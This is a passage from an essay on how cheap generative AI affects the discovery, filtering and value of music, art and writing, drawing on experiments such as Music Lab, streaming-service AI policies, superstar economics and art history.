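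Simon thought that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. In a passage quoted on the blog Hapgood (2018), he suggests that his friends work out what a newspaper costs them, including the time they spend reading it. The same is true of art, since even a free album takes forty minutes to hear, whether it is good or bad.

### Twenty songs at random

In the earlier example, cheap tools raise the number of new songs from 10,000 to 100,000, and the number of good ones from 100 to 500. If a listener has time to try 20 songs and picks them at random, her chance of hearing at least one good song falls from 18% to under 10%, even though there are five times as many good songs.

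Now suppose that something removes bad songs, but no good ones, before she picks. This table gives the average number of good songs among her 20.

| Bad songs removed | 10,000 songs, 100 good | 100,000 songs, 500 good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| All | 20 | 20 |

With the same imperfect filter, she always does worse after the flood. To do as well as before, she needs one that lets through about half as large a share of the bad songs. With a perfect filter, she gets 20 good songs either way, but they should be better after the flood, because they are the best 20 of 500 instead of the best 20 of 100.

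### Eight versions of the same chart

The easiest way to filter songs is to see what other people play, which is how charts and best-seller lists work. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how well this picks out the best songs. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, chose which songs to play, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it.

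Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in this independent group could not follow one another's choices, so the researchers used the group's downloads to measure each song's quality. The other participants also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split them at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The same songs therefore got eight separate starts with the same kind of listeners.

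Different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th out of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. To measure how unpredictable a song's success was, the researchers compared its share of downloads in every pair of worlds:

*u* = average of |*m*ⱼ − *m*ₖ|

Here *m*ⱼ and *m*ₖ are the song's shares of downloads in worlds *j* and *k*. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another has a gap of 4 percentage points. The eight worlds make 28 pairs. The average gap was larger than the gap between random halves of the independent group, so the differences weren't just due to which listeners happened to be in each world. The most popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the independent group. In a second experiment, the site ranked the songs by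 popularity instead of scattering them across a grid, and success became even more unequal and harder to predict.

Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs "never do very badly" and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. According to Watts, a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

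These results only partly support the hope that exceptional work will always be found. "Best" here means best liked by visitors to one website, which isn't the same as artistic merit. Every visitor could also see the whole list of 48 songs, and there were about 300 participants per song. By contrast, a streaming service with ten million listeners and 150,000 new songs a day would have more than five new songs per listener after a year. The experiment suggests that listeners will usually recognise an exceptional song if enough of them hear it, but it doesn't show that enough of them will hear it when there are so many others.

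A songwriter who can hear the finished song before release may know how good it is, but she may still have to forecast its popularity, which depends partly on who happens to play it first.

### Half the uploads and very little of the listening

Streaming services now receive far more new music than anyone can sort by ear. The French service Deezer received 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and nearly 75,000 by April 2026, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) put the number at close to 90,000 by October, or more than half of all new tracks on peak days. If each track lasts three minutes, playing one day's AI uploads nonstop would take more than six months.

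Those tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, which found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Streaming services generally share out royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can upload songs and have bots play them. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but the fraudster can spread them over 10,000 songs, at a hundred plays each. This takes a huge number of songs, which generators supply for almost nothing. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties this way, using hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

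Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had found no sign that the AI songs were a new musical scene or that young people were switching to them. He described much of the material as essentially spam.

If 85% of the streams of AI songs on Deezer are fake, real people listening to AI songs account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams there. Apple's figures are similar. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said in August that entirely AI-generated music made up more than a third of the music uploaded each month but less than 0.5% of plays, according to 爱范儿's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026).

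Deezer's figure partly reflects its own policy, because it has kept AI songs out of its recommendations since 2025. Apple's figure is better evidence of what listeners want, since 爱范儿 describes Apple as labelling AI songs without hiding or demoting them. But both companies compare new uploads with all listening, and people mostly play older music. If recent releases got a quarter of all plays, AI songs' 0.5% share on Apple would become 2% of recent-release plays, still far below their one-third share of uploads. AI books have done much better, accounting for about an eighth of the use of new e-books in 2025.

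AI-generated music can reach many people even if it makes up a small share of listening. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. Even if only one playlist song in 500 were AI-generated, someone with 420 songs would have a 57% chance of having at least one.

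### How the services filter

The services have adopted different rules. Deezer uses detection software to label fully AI-generated tracks and keep them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. By the end of the year, it plans to let users hide these tracks from their search results too.

Spotify's main label concerns the artist's identity. In 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown attracted a large number of streams before listeners learned that its members didn't exist. A debate about transparency followed (Fortune, 2026). Since September, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles that seem to show a real person but use an AI-generated identity. Artists can declare this themselves, or Spotify's reviewers can decide, starting with profiles above a certain audience size. By default, the service doesn't recommend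 music by AI Personas, though people can still search for and follow them.

Spotify also has a separate filter for spam. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that the company has stopped recommending 50 million tracks this year, based partly on how often people skip them. It deleted another 75 million over the past year.

Apple is making its "Made With AI" labels compulsory. Record labels and distributors must tell Apple when AI created "a material portion" of a song, its artwork or its video (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*).

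Tidal, a smaller service, has gone furthest. It stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated tracks this summer and will ban them from 9 December. Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*, reports that such tracks made up over 43% of submissions in the previous 90 days. (Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, puts the number of tracks due for deletion at about 27 million.)

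| Service | What the rule covers | How the service finds out | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Music | Songs, artwork and videos with a material portion made by AI | Labels and distributors declare it | A visible label, due later this year |
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks | Detection software | A label and no recommendations |
| Spotify | Realistic artist identities made by AI | Artists declare it or reviewers decide | A badge and, by default, no recommendations |
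| Tidal | Fully AI-generated tracks | Detection software | Deletion from 9 December |

### What the filters get wrong

Each of these rules misses some of its targets. In 2025 Deezer's detector recognised only songs from certain generators, and its researchers acknowledged that people could get around it. The company says the detector has since become better at spotting songs from tools it wasn't trained on. Apple relies on the honesty of whoever delivers the music, and someone running a streaming fraud has little reason to be honest.

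Spotify bases its badge on the artist's identity, not on how they made the music. A woman who writes, sings and plays everything herself but uses a realistic AI-generated face would probably get the badge, while a man who generates an entire album and posts it under his own name and photograph wouldn't. Judging identity is practical because it is usually easier to tell whether an artist exists than whether a song counts as AI music. Many songs are now partly AI-generated, and Sam Duboff, who works on artist policy at Spotify, acknowledges in TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) that AI music is hard to define.

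The more serious error is to exclude a human musician by mistake. There is little public evidence on how often this happens, but even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes at this scale. If 90,000 human-made tracks arrived each day and the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would flag about 33,000 of them a year. Those songs would lose their recommendations on Deezer and disappear from Tidal, so Tidal's detector would have to be much more accurate to keep the harm down to the same level.

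Spotify notifies artists when its reviewers apply the AI Persona badge and lets them appeal. Mistakes by its spam filter are probably harder to notice, because a song that the service has quietly stopped recommending looks much like one that nobody wants. Filters that learn from which songs listeners skip may also penalise music that takes several hearings to enjoy.

Newcomers are most exposed to these mistakes. Spotify says its "Verified" badge, which confirms that an artist is a real person, covers more than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for. But hardly anyone searches for a singer who released her first song last week. She depends on recommendations, but Spotify has very little information about her.

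Deleting unpopular music also risks losing work that people would later value. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that Deezer plans to remove tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months. Most of these tracks will be no loss. But Vermeer's reputation could recover after more than a century of neglect only because people had kept his paintings.

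### Do the rules serve listeners or musicians?

Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, argues that these rules protect one class of producers instead of listeners' taste. He writes that the algorithm can bury a song everybody skips after seven seconds, and the service can withhold the money from someone who fakes plays. Neither step requires knowing whether AI made the song. He also points out that nearly everyone in Deezer's own blind test failed to tell AI songs from human ones. If people need a label to know they should dislike a song, the label isn't measuring quality.

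Tidal replies that musicians shouldn't be "buried under tracks no one asked for" (quoted in Morales, 2026, *Tidal to ban AI-generated music and remove more than 27 million tracks*). But Tidal also says that 96% of AI-generated songs get no plays. Those songs take no listening time or royalties from other musicians, although they can still clutter search results and lists of new releases. Human-made songs go unplayed too. The data company Luminate found that about a quarter of the 184 million tracks on streaming services had no plays in 2023, when few of them were AI-generated.

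Simon's point about attention provides a better reply. A service can learn that people skip a song only by playing it to them. If it needed 100 test plays to judge each song, Deezer's 90,000 daily AI tracks would need nine million plays a day, or nearly one unwanted test for each listener on a service with ten million. Checking each song's origin first avoids most of these tests. In terms of the selection model, the service is using origin to forecast quality, and the forecast is probably good at present. It will become less accurate if AI songs improve, and relying on it is already unfair to anyone who has spent weeks making a good AI song.

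Charging per song would be a less unfair way to limit uploads. Some distributors let people upload unlimited songs for a flat yearly fee. If they charged one dollar per song instead, a band would pay $10 for a ten-song album, while someone uploading 10,000 tracks would pay $10,000. This would restore a small barrier to entry without anyone having to decide what counts as AI music. The fee would also burden poor musicians with many songs, though much less than the price of a studio once did.

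Surveys suggest that listeners want information more than exclusion. In the November survey that Wendel describes, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service was recommending fully AI-generated music, but only 41% wanted to filter it out, and 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Labels with an optional switch would suit these people better than a rule that applies to everyone. (Deezer commissioned the survey and sells detection software, so it has an interest in the demand for labels.)

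Geudens is right that the rules partly protect producers, and Spotify more or less says so when it explains that its recommendations focus on "authentic artists building careers in music". Protecting producers could still be good for listeners in the long run if it helps beginners earn enough to keep practising. But little money is at stake for now, because Deezer already withholds royalties on fraudulent plays, and the remaining plays of AI songs are less than half a percent of the total. Excluding AI songs is much easier to justify as spam control than as support for musicians.

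### The gatekeepers after production

Gatekeeping now happens after a work is produced instead of before. In 1985, a songwriter whom every label had turned down usually had no record to release. Today she can have one on every major streaming service within days, but the services may never recommend it to anyone.

The services can assess the finished song, but much of the new filtering doesn't judge its quality. The label executive at least considered whether the song was any good, while Deezer's detector checks only whether a machine made it. Skips and saves are closer to a judgement of quality, but they come only from people who have heard the song, and the Music Lab results suggest that the first few listeners can strongly influence how it does afterwards.

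There may also be fewer gatekeepers. A band that one label rejected could try another. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) puts Spotify's share of the global streaming market at over 30%, so one change to its recommendations affects a large part of the world's listeners at once. But being left out is less final than it was, because a song that Spotify doesn't recommend can still spread through a friend's message or turn up in a film ten years later, as long as nobody has deleted it.

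## What exceptional work is worth when good work is cheap

A great song can find its audience and still earn its maker very little if listeners can get something almost as good for free. It could also earn more than before, because so few other songs come close. Its earnings depend mainly on how good the cheap alternatives are and whether buyers can tell the difference.

### Why slightly better can mean far richer

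In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why a few performers earn many times more than others who are nearly as good. First, weaker work is a poor substitute for better work, so hearing several mediocre singers doesn't add up to hearing a great one. Second, copies are cheap, so the best singer can supply everyone who wants to hear her. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had doubted that any singer would earn much more than the £10,000 that Elizabeth Billington reportedly made in a season around 1800, because only so many people can hear a human voice, a limit that recording later removed.

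Suppose Anna's singing has a quality of 100 and Beth's has a quality of 95, and listeners will pay up to ten cents per point to hear either. If they can sing only in halls with 1,000 seats, and more people want to come than will fit, Anna earns $10,000 a night and Beth earns $9,500. Now suppose both sell albums that cost nothing to copy, and a million listeners each want one album. Even if Beth cuts her price almost to zero, Anna can charge just under 50 cents and win every customer. Anna earns about $500,000 and Beth earns nothing. In practice, tastes differ, so Beth would sell some albums, but a 5% difference in quality can still produce a huge difference in income.

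Moshe Adler argued in *Stardom and Talent* (1985) that stars could arise even if everyone were equally talented. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about her, and they learn partly by talking to other fans. This makes it easier to follow an artist their friends already follow, so a small early lead can grow into stardom. This fits the Music Lab experiment, in which the same song came first in one world and 40th in another.

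J. K. Rowling accidentally tested how much an author's name affects sales in 2013, when she published a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, under the name Robert Galbraith. Reviewers liked it, but it sold only about 1,500 hardbacks in Britain in three months. After a newspaper revealed that she had written it, the same text went straight to the top of Amazon's best-seller list.

Most stars probably owe something to both talent and shared attention, but how much they owe to each matters when a generator can match their work. On Rosen's account, a free song as good as Anna's leaves her with no income. On Adler's, she keeps her audience, because people want to hear what their friends are hearing, and nobody else knows a song that a listener has just generated.

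### When cheap work hurts the best, and when it helps

In the album example, the most Anna can charge is

*p* = *k*(*q* − *a*) + *h*

Here *q* is the quality of her album, *a* is the quality of a free alternative, and *k* is what listeners pay per point (ten cents). The human-made premium, *h*, is the extra that people pay when they believe a person made the work, and it is zero if a person made the alternative too. When there are several alternatives, the one that gives the lowest price sets the limit.

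| Free alternatives to Anna's album | Her price | Her income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beth (95) | $0.50 | $500,000 |
| Beth, and a generated album of quality 80 | $0.50 | $500,000 |
| Beth, and a generated album of quality 98 | $0.20 | $200,000 |
| A generated album of quality 80, after Beth has given up | $2.00 | $2 million |
| Beth, and a generated album of quality 98, with a $1 human-made premium | $0.50 | $500,000 |
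| A generated album of quality 98, after Beth has given up, with a $1 premium | $1.20 | $1.2 million |

A generator takes most of Anna's income if it is almost as good as she is, but does her no direct harm if it is worse than Beth. Even a mediocre generator could make Beth give up, though, if she had been living on background music for adverts and it took that work. Anna would then have lost her closest rival and could charge four times as much. Listeners would be worse off, because they would pay $1.50 more for the same album. A rising price for the best work is therefore not a sign that art is doing well.

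A premium for human-made music helps Anna compete with machines, but not with Beth or with dead musicians. People can still listen to every human-made album in the catalogue, and more generated music doesn't make those albums rarer. Human origin is more likely to become scarce in new work, especially work that somebody has to commission or watch in person.

### The value-collapse model

Anna can charge for her advantage only if listeners notice it. Wenjun Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models what happens when they can't. The paper compares work that draws on years of human learning with generated work that looks similar on the surface. Buyers would prefer the first kind, but they have to check each item to find out which it is. Checking is worth the trouble only if

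*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*ᵥ

where *g* is how reliably a check can tell the two apart (from 0 to 1), Δ*q* is how much more the human work is worth to the buyer, and *c*ᵥ is the cost of checking. Once buyers stop checking, they pay one price for everything, based on the average value of the pool:

*p̄* = λ*q*ₕ + (1 − λ)*q*ₗ

Here λ is the share of works that come from human learning, *q*ₕ is the value of those works, and *q*ₗ is the value of the rest.

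Suppose an illustration by a trained artist is worth $100 to a magazine and a generated one is worth $40. Checking which kind it is costs $10. If the check tells the two apart half the time, it is worth up to $30, so the magazine checks. When generators improve until the check works only 10% of the time (*g* = 0.1), it is worth only $6 and the magazine stops. If 60 of every 100 illustrations on offer come from trained artists, the pooled price is their average value, $76.

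Now suppose the artists' costs are spread evenly between $50 and $90. Those who need more than $76 leave, and 39 remain. That lowers the average, so the price falls to about $70 and only 29 stay. The cycle repeats, leaving 23 artists, then 18, 13, 7 and finally none. The magazine ends up paying $40 for generated pictures, although each of the 60 artists could have made a picture worth more than it cost.

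The economist George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, using second-hand cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car, or "lemon", offer an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which makes the average car on sale worse. Cao adds the decision whether to check, which gives a reason why a market that used to work might fail. As generators improve, checking becomes less useful, so generated work can drive out human work even while it is still worse.

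The model depends on some strong assumptions. Human work has to be worth more to buyers in a way they can't easily detect. But listeners can sample a song for free, and if they never notice a difference, it is hard to say what they have lost. Cao accepts that replacing human work may be efficient when generated work is as good and people simply consume it, but worries more about research, where new work builds on earlier work. Art is partly like research in this respect, since directors learn from other directors' films.

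The makers also have to be anonymous for the model to apply. Akerlof pointed out that brand names and guarantees can keep a market from failing, because a seller with a reputation loses future sales by cheating. A known illustrator's name works the same way, so the magazine doesn't have to check her pictures one by one. The model therefore fits stock music and unsigned illustration much better than it fits the music of a star like Taylor Swift.

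Cao's evidence comes mostly from academic publishing, law and software security, and the evidence from art markets fits less well. The stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied had a pooled price, but the artists who left seem to have been mostly the weaker ones. Buyers don't pay one pooled price on CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that architects and game designers use. One in six models uploaded there in the year to May 2026 was AI-generated, but these models made up only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The average AI sale brought in a little over two-fifths as much as the average sale of other models. CGTrader's customers are professionals who build things with the models they buy, so they may be unusually good at checking quality.

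### How close is the substitute?

The price of the best work depends heavily on *a*, the quality of the cheap alternative. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) ran the most careful test for prose in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, which compared 28 trained writers with language models. Nearly all the writers were on graduate creative-writing courses, and several have since won major fellowships or signed with big publishers. They wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Alice Munro and Kazuo Ishiguro, for $75 a passage and with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author.

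In a second condition, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Three of the expert writers and five ordinary readers judged each pair of passages without knowing that one came from a machine, and the majority decided. The writers never judged their own work.

| Share of pairs in which judges preferred the human passage | Expert judges | Ordinary readers |
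| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing quality, prompted models | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned model | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred the human passages until the model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, and then they preferred the machine's. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told these expert writers which passages they had preferred, one was "pretty horrified". Ordinary readers slightly preferred the machine's passages even without fine-tuning. They agreed with each other much less than the experts did, and tended to favour prose that was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was famous for long sentences.

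These were short imitations, and the original authors didn't compete, because judges might have recognised their published passages. A model could write a better page of imitation Marilynne Robinson than a gifted student could, but we can't infer from this whether a model can write a novel as good as hers. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available, so the results probably understate how close a substitute today's models are.

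In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 of them well-regarded human works and 26 of them AI images submitted by people who make them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 11,123 people who tried to tell them apart. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-generated. Even among the people who disliked AI art most, 47% chose an AI image as their favourite, a little below the 52% expected if they had picked at random. Because this test compared good human art with hand-picked AI images, it is better evidence about the top of the quality range than most tests are, though a small picture on a screen leaves out much of what makes a large painting impressive.

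Earlier and smaller studies had similar results. In *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Van Hees et al. (2023) found that people shown pairs of unlabelled pictures preferred those from DALL·E 2, a generator that now looks primitive. For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned drawings, logos and watercolours from artists and had a generator produce new versions of them. Participants rated the AI versions as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes, although the generator had started from the artists' own pictures.

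In a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance songs, people said they were more likely to listen again to the AI-generated songs than to the human-made ones (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026).

In the newest comparison, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people redesigned simple computer games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent and testing the result after each one. A language model did the same job with a single message and no chance to play the game. Other participants then said how much of their own money they would pay to play each game instead of the basic version. They offered 47 cents on average for the model's games and 37 cents for people's. They offered more for games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, than for the amateurs' games, but still less than for the model's.

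Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for outstanding human designers. The model's games led at every decile of price except the lowest, though not always by a statistically significant margin. They led even in the highest deciles, where hundreds of different people might be expected to produce a few brilliant games and one model given the same request over and over might not. This weakens the hope that people keep their advantage at the top, but only to a limited extent, because a designer with three messages and a minute of a player's time can't show what she would do in a year.

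### Do people pay more for human-made work?

People rate a work differently when they know who made it. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) report six experiments with almost 3,000 people in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* and found that the same picture seemed less valuable when it was labelled as AI-made. The effect was strongest for skill and monetary value, and weaker for qualities such as emotional intensity. It was much smaller when people didn't have to compare human and AI work directly. Human-made pictures seemed more creative beside AI pictures, but Columbia Business School, where the research took place, says they gained nothing when AI wasn't mentioned. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) similarly reports that people preferred human art when choosing between two pictures, but that this preference didn't show up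 reliably when they rated pictures one at a time.

In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. They didn't have to spend any money to say so, however, and experiments with real money have produced much less consistent results.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that it came from ChatGPT. Both groups then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of dull typing they would do for it. The group that knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest gaps in authenticity and literary merit. But the two groups' offers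 differed by only 0.2 cents. Even the 37% who said they valued human writing more offered no less for the AI story. (They had already read half of it, so they may just have wanted to know what happened. Some of them might never have started a story with an AI label.)

Labels made no difference to payments for the computer games either. Players offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer didn't help. But every game had AI-written code, so the experiment compared a person working with an AI to an AI alone, which is a weak test of whether people would pay for something made entirely by hand.

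Other experiments find a premium for human-made work. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that telling people a song was AI-generated reduced what they would pay to hear it, mainly among pop listeners, while an earlier experiment with dance music had found no effect on people's evaluations. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) describes an auction experiment by Mandel and Imas in which people bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even a little AI involvement lowered bids substantially.

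One possible explanation is that people care more about who made a thing when they will own it or feel attached to the artist than when they want a few minutes of entertainment. That would fit the auctions, the games and the short story, and perhaps the difference between pop and dance music, but nobody has tested it directly. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a planned larger experiment that would help test part of this explanation. About a thousand people will bid real money for labelled prints and for mugs with haiku on them. The researchers will use only pictures and poems whose origin people can't guess, so any difference in bids should come from the label.

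Most artists would be unwise to count on the premium for now. Most of the studies find that people like a work less when they think a machine made it, but it is much less clear that they will pay more for human work.

### Originals and performances

A physical painting remains scarce no matter how many pictures a generator makes. In November 2025, Gustav Klimt's portrait of Elisabeth Lederer sold at Sotheby's for $236.4 million, although anyone can look at a good photograph of it for free. The economist Thorstein Veblen explained this kind of price in 1899 with an example, retold in Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*, of two spoons that look identical, one wrought by hand from silver and the other made by machine. People value the handmade spoon more once they know which it is, partly because owning it displays their wealth.

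Sellers of AI art have noticed the appeal of a unique object. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes a picture in Christie's first AI auction that an AI system called Keke generated and a group of British painters then copied by hand in acrylic and oil on linen. The whole auction raised more than $700,000, beating estimates, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. A portrait of Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da had sold for $1.08 million a few months earlier. Novelty probably explains much of these prices, and it will fade as such works become common.

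Scarcity alone does not make a work valuable. In 2021, buyers paid large sums for NFTs, digital certificates that made one copy of an image officially unique. Monthly trading then fell by about 97% between January and September 2022. The certificates were as rare as before, but fewer people wanted them. Demand for originals by famous painters can fall too. Worldwide art sales fell by 12% in 2024, to an estimated $57.5 billion, and sales of the most expensive works fell furthest, according to Art Basel and UBS's annual report. That drop can be explained without AI, since rich people's spending on paintings has always gone up and down.

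Live performance brings back Marshall's limit on how many people can hear a voice. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour took in about $2.08 billion from 149 shows in 2023 and 2024, or roughly $200 per ticket. The tour's total was about a tenth of the $20.4 billion that music streaming brought in worldwide in 2024. At a commonly quoted rate of 0.4 cents per play, one ticket generated the same revenue as 50,000 streams.

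Concert income goes mostly to performers who are already famous. The economist Alan Krueger found that the top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003. Around 44% of Britain's small music venues lost money in 2024, according to the Music Venue Trust. A singer who loses her recording income to a generator can't simply replace it with ticket sales unless people already want to see her.

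A concert can also sell without the artist present. Since 2022, more than three million people have bought tickets to see digital versions of ABBA perform in London with a live band. The audience knows the four singers aren't there. People seem to be paying for songs they love, a famous name and a night out with other fans, as Adler would expect. A generator could supply the music and images, but it would have much more trouble supplying an audience that has listened to ABBA for fifty years.

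### Names and proof of origin

An artist's name can keep its value even when others can imitate her style, because fans want her next song in particular. But a name is only useful if buyers can trust it, and they can be wrong about whether a person made something.

In the picture test, people said a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while other people said this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern was just as strong when the favourite was AI-generated. Between a third and two-fifths of people in every group, including those most hostile to AI art, chose an AI image as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng can't say whether people took beauty as a sign of a human maker or enjoyed a picture more because they believed a person had made it. Either way, if people pay extra for human work but have to guess which work is human,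 some of the extra money will go to the best machine-made pictures.

McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want governments to treat proof of human origin as a basic service for workers instead of a luxury label. They predict that AI will eliminate much of the middle tier of creative work, and that most of the money will go to the owners of AI systems, with a smaller amount going to people whose presence buyers can verify. They concede that factories usually drove down skilled craftsmen's earnings instead of making the craftsmen prized, and that the premium at the top may be high but support only a few livelihoods.

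Proof that a person made a work is also hardest to get when it would be most valuable. A creator who uses AI has a reason to hide it if a label would reduce her sales, and in the model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), compulsory labels stop being worthwhile for a platform once AI work becomes good and cheap enough. An established painter can let a buyer visit her studio and a singer can perform live, but a novelist has no equally convincing way to show that she wrote her own book, especially if it is her first.

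## Rarity, repetition and the pleasure of art

A work can keep its quality and its price and still give people less pleasure than it once did. Beato worries that constant availability does this to music. This is the hardest part of the scarcity argument to test, because no one records pleasure the way they record sales.

### The most expensive blue

Painters in medieval and Renaissance Europe made their finest blue, ultramarine, from lapis lazuli, a stone imported from what is now Afghanistan. They often used the pigment for the Virgin Mary's robe. In *The Colors of Her Coat*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a peasant who sees slightly faded blues on lords and banners, but the perfect blue only on the Virgin in church. The peasant decides that this must be the true religion. In the nineteenth century, chemists learned to make ultramarine artificially, and by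 about 1960 the French artist Yves Klein was covering whole canvases with a synthetic version. Alexander admits that he would walk past one and wish it were a picture of something.

Contracts between clients and painters support part of this story, though nobody wrote down what the peasants felt. Baxandall (1978), in *Pittura ed esperienze sociali nell'Italia del Quattrocento*, the Italian edition of a study of Renaissance painters and their clients, explains that ultramarine came in grades costing one, two or four florins an ounce. In 1408 Gherardo Starnina agreed to paint frescoes of the Virgin's life in Empoli, using two-florin blue for Mary and one-florin blue for everything else. The better blue did mark her out, but painters didn't keep ultramarine for her alone, and Sassetta used it for the robe that Saint Francis gives away.

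During the fifteenth century, clients wrote less in their contracts about gold and ultramarine and more about who would do the painting. Piero della Francesca's contract of 1445 forbade any other painter to touch the picture. When Fra Angelico worked for the Pope in 1447, he earned 200 florins a year, while his chief assistant earned 84 and two others earned 12 each. A client could therefore show off by paying for the master's own time. In 1485 Botticelli received 75 florins for an altarpiece: two for blue, 38 for gold and preparing the panel, and 35 for "his brush".

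The change was gradual, and Baxandall describes only a tendency among some clients. Domenico Ghirlandaio's contract of the same year, which SUNY Oneonta publishes in English, required him both to paint everything himself and to use blue worth about four florins an ounce. Borso d'Este, the Duke of Ferrara, paid for frescoes by the square foot.

Ultramarine was still expensive and gold had become scarcer, so abundance didn't cause this change. Baxandall connects it partly with fashion, since rich men were also giving up gold cloth for black. Clients moved their money from one scarce thing to another, which fits the claim that people want art to contain something costly. But what they counted as costly changed within a few generations, and few people think Florentine painting got worse as the gold disappeared.

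### What copies take away

The best-known theory of how copying affects the experience of art comes from *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* (Benjamin, 1936), which argued that even a perfect copy lacks the original's unique existence in one place. A painting has hung in particular rooms, belonged to particular people and cracked in particular ways, and this history makes it authentic and gives it authority. Benjamin used the word "aura" for the quality that copies lack, and thought it withered as photographs and records replaced one object with thousands.

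He saw gains in this as well as losses, though people often quote him as if he only regretted it. A photograph or a record can reach people wherever they are. Copying also freed art from what he called its "parasitical dependence on ritual". The earliest art served magic and religion, and he thought that later reverence for beauty was a remnant of this. He had the highest hopes for film. He wrote that the same public that rejected a Picasso could enjoy a Chaplin film and judge it well, because people in a cinema react together, and enjoying a film and criticising it become one activity. He even defended inattentive viewing. People get to know buildings by habit, while using them, and he thought they could take in films in much the same way.

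Aura has survived reproduction better than Benjamin expected. Visitors to the Louvre queue to see the *Mona Lisa* although they already know it from copies, and the copies are probably why most of them come. Photographers sell small numbered editions to collectors who want an "authentic" print, although Benjamin wrote that asking for one makes no sense. Reproduction seems to have increased the aura of at least a few very famous objects.

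### A flood of imitations

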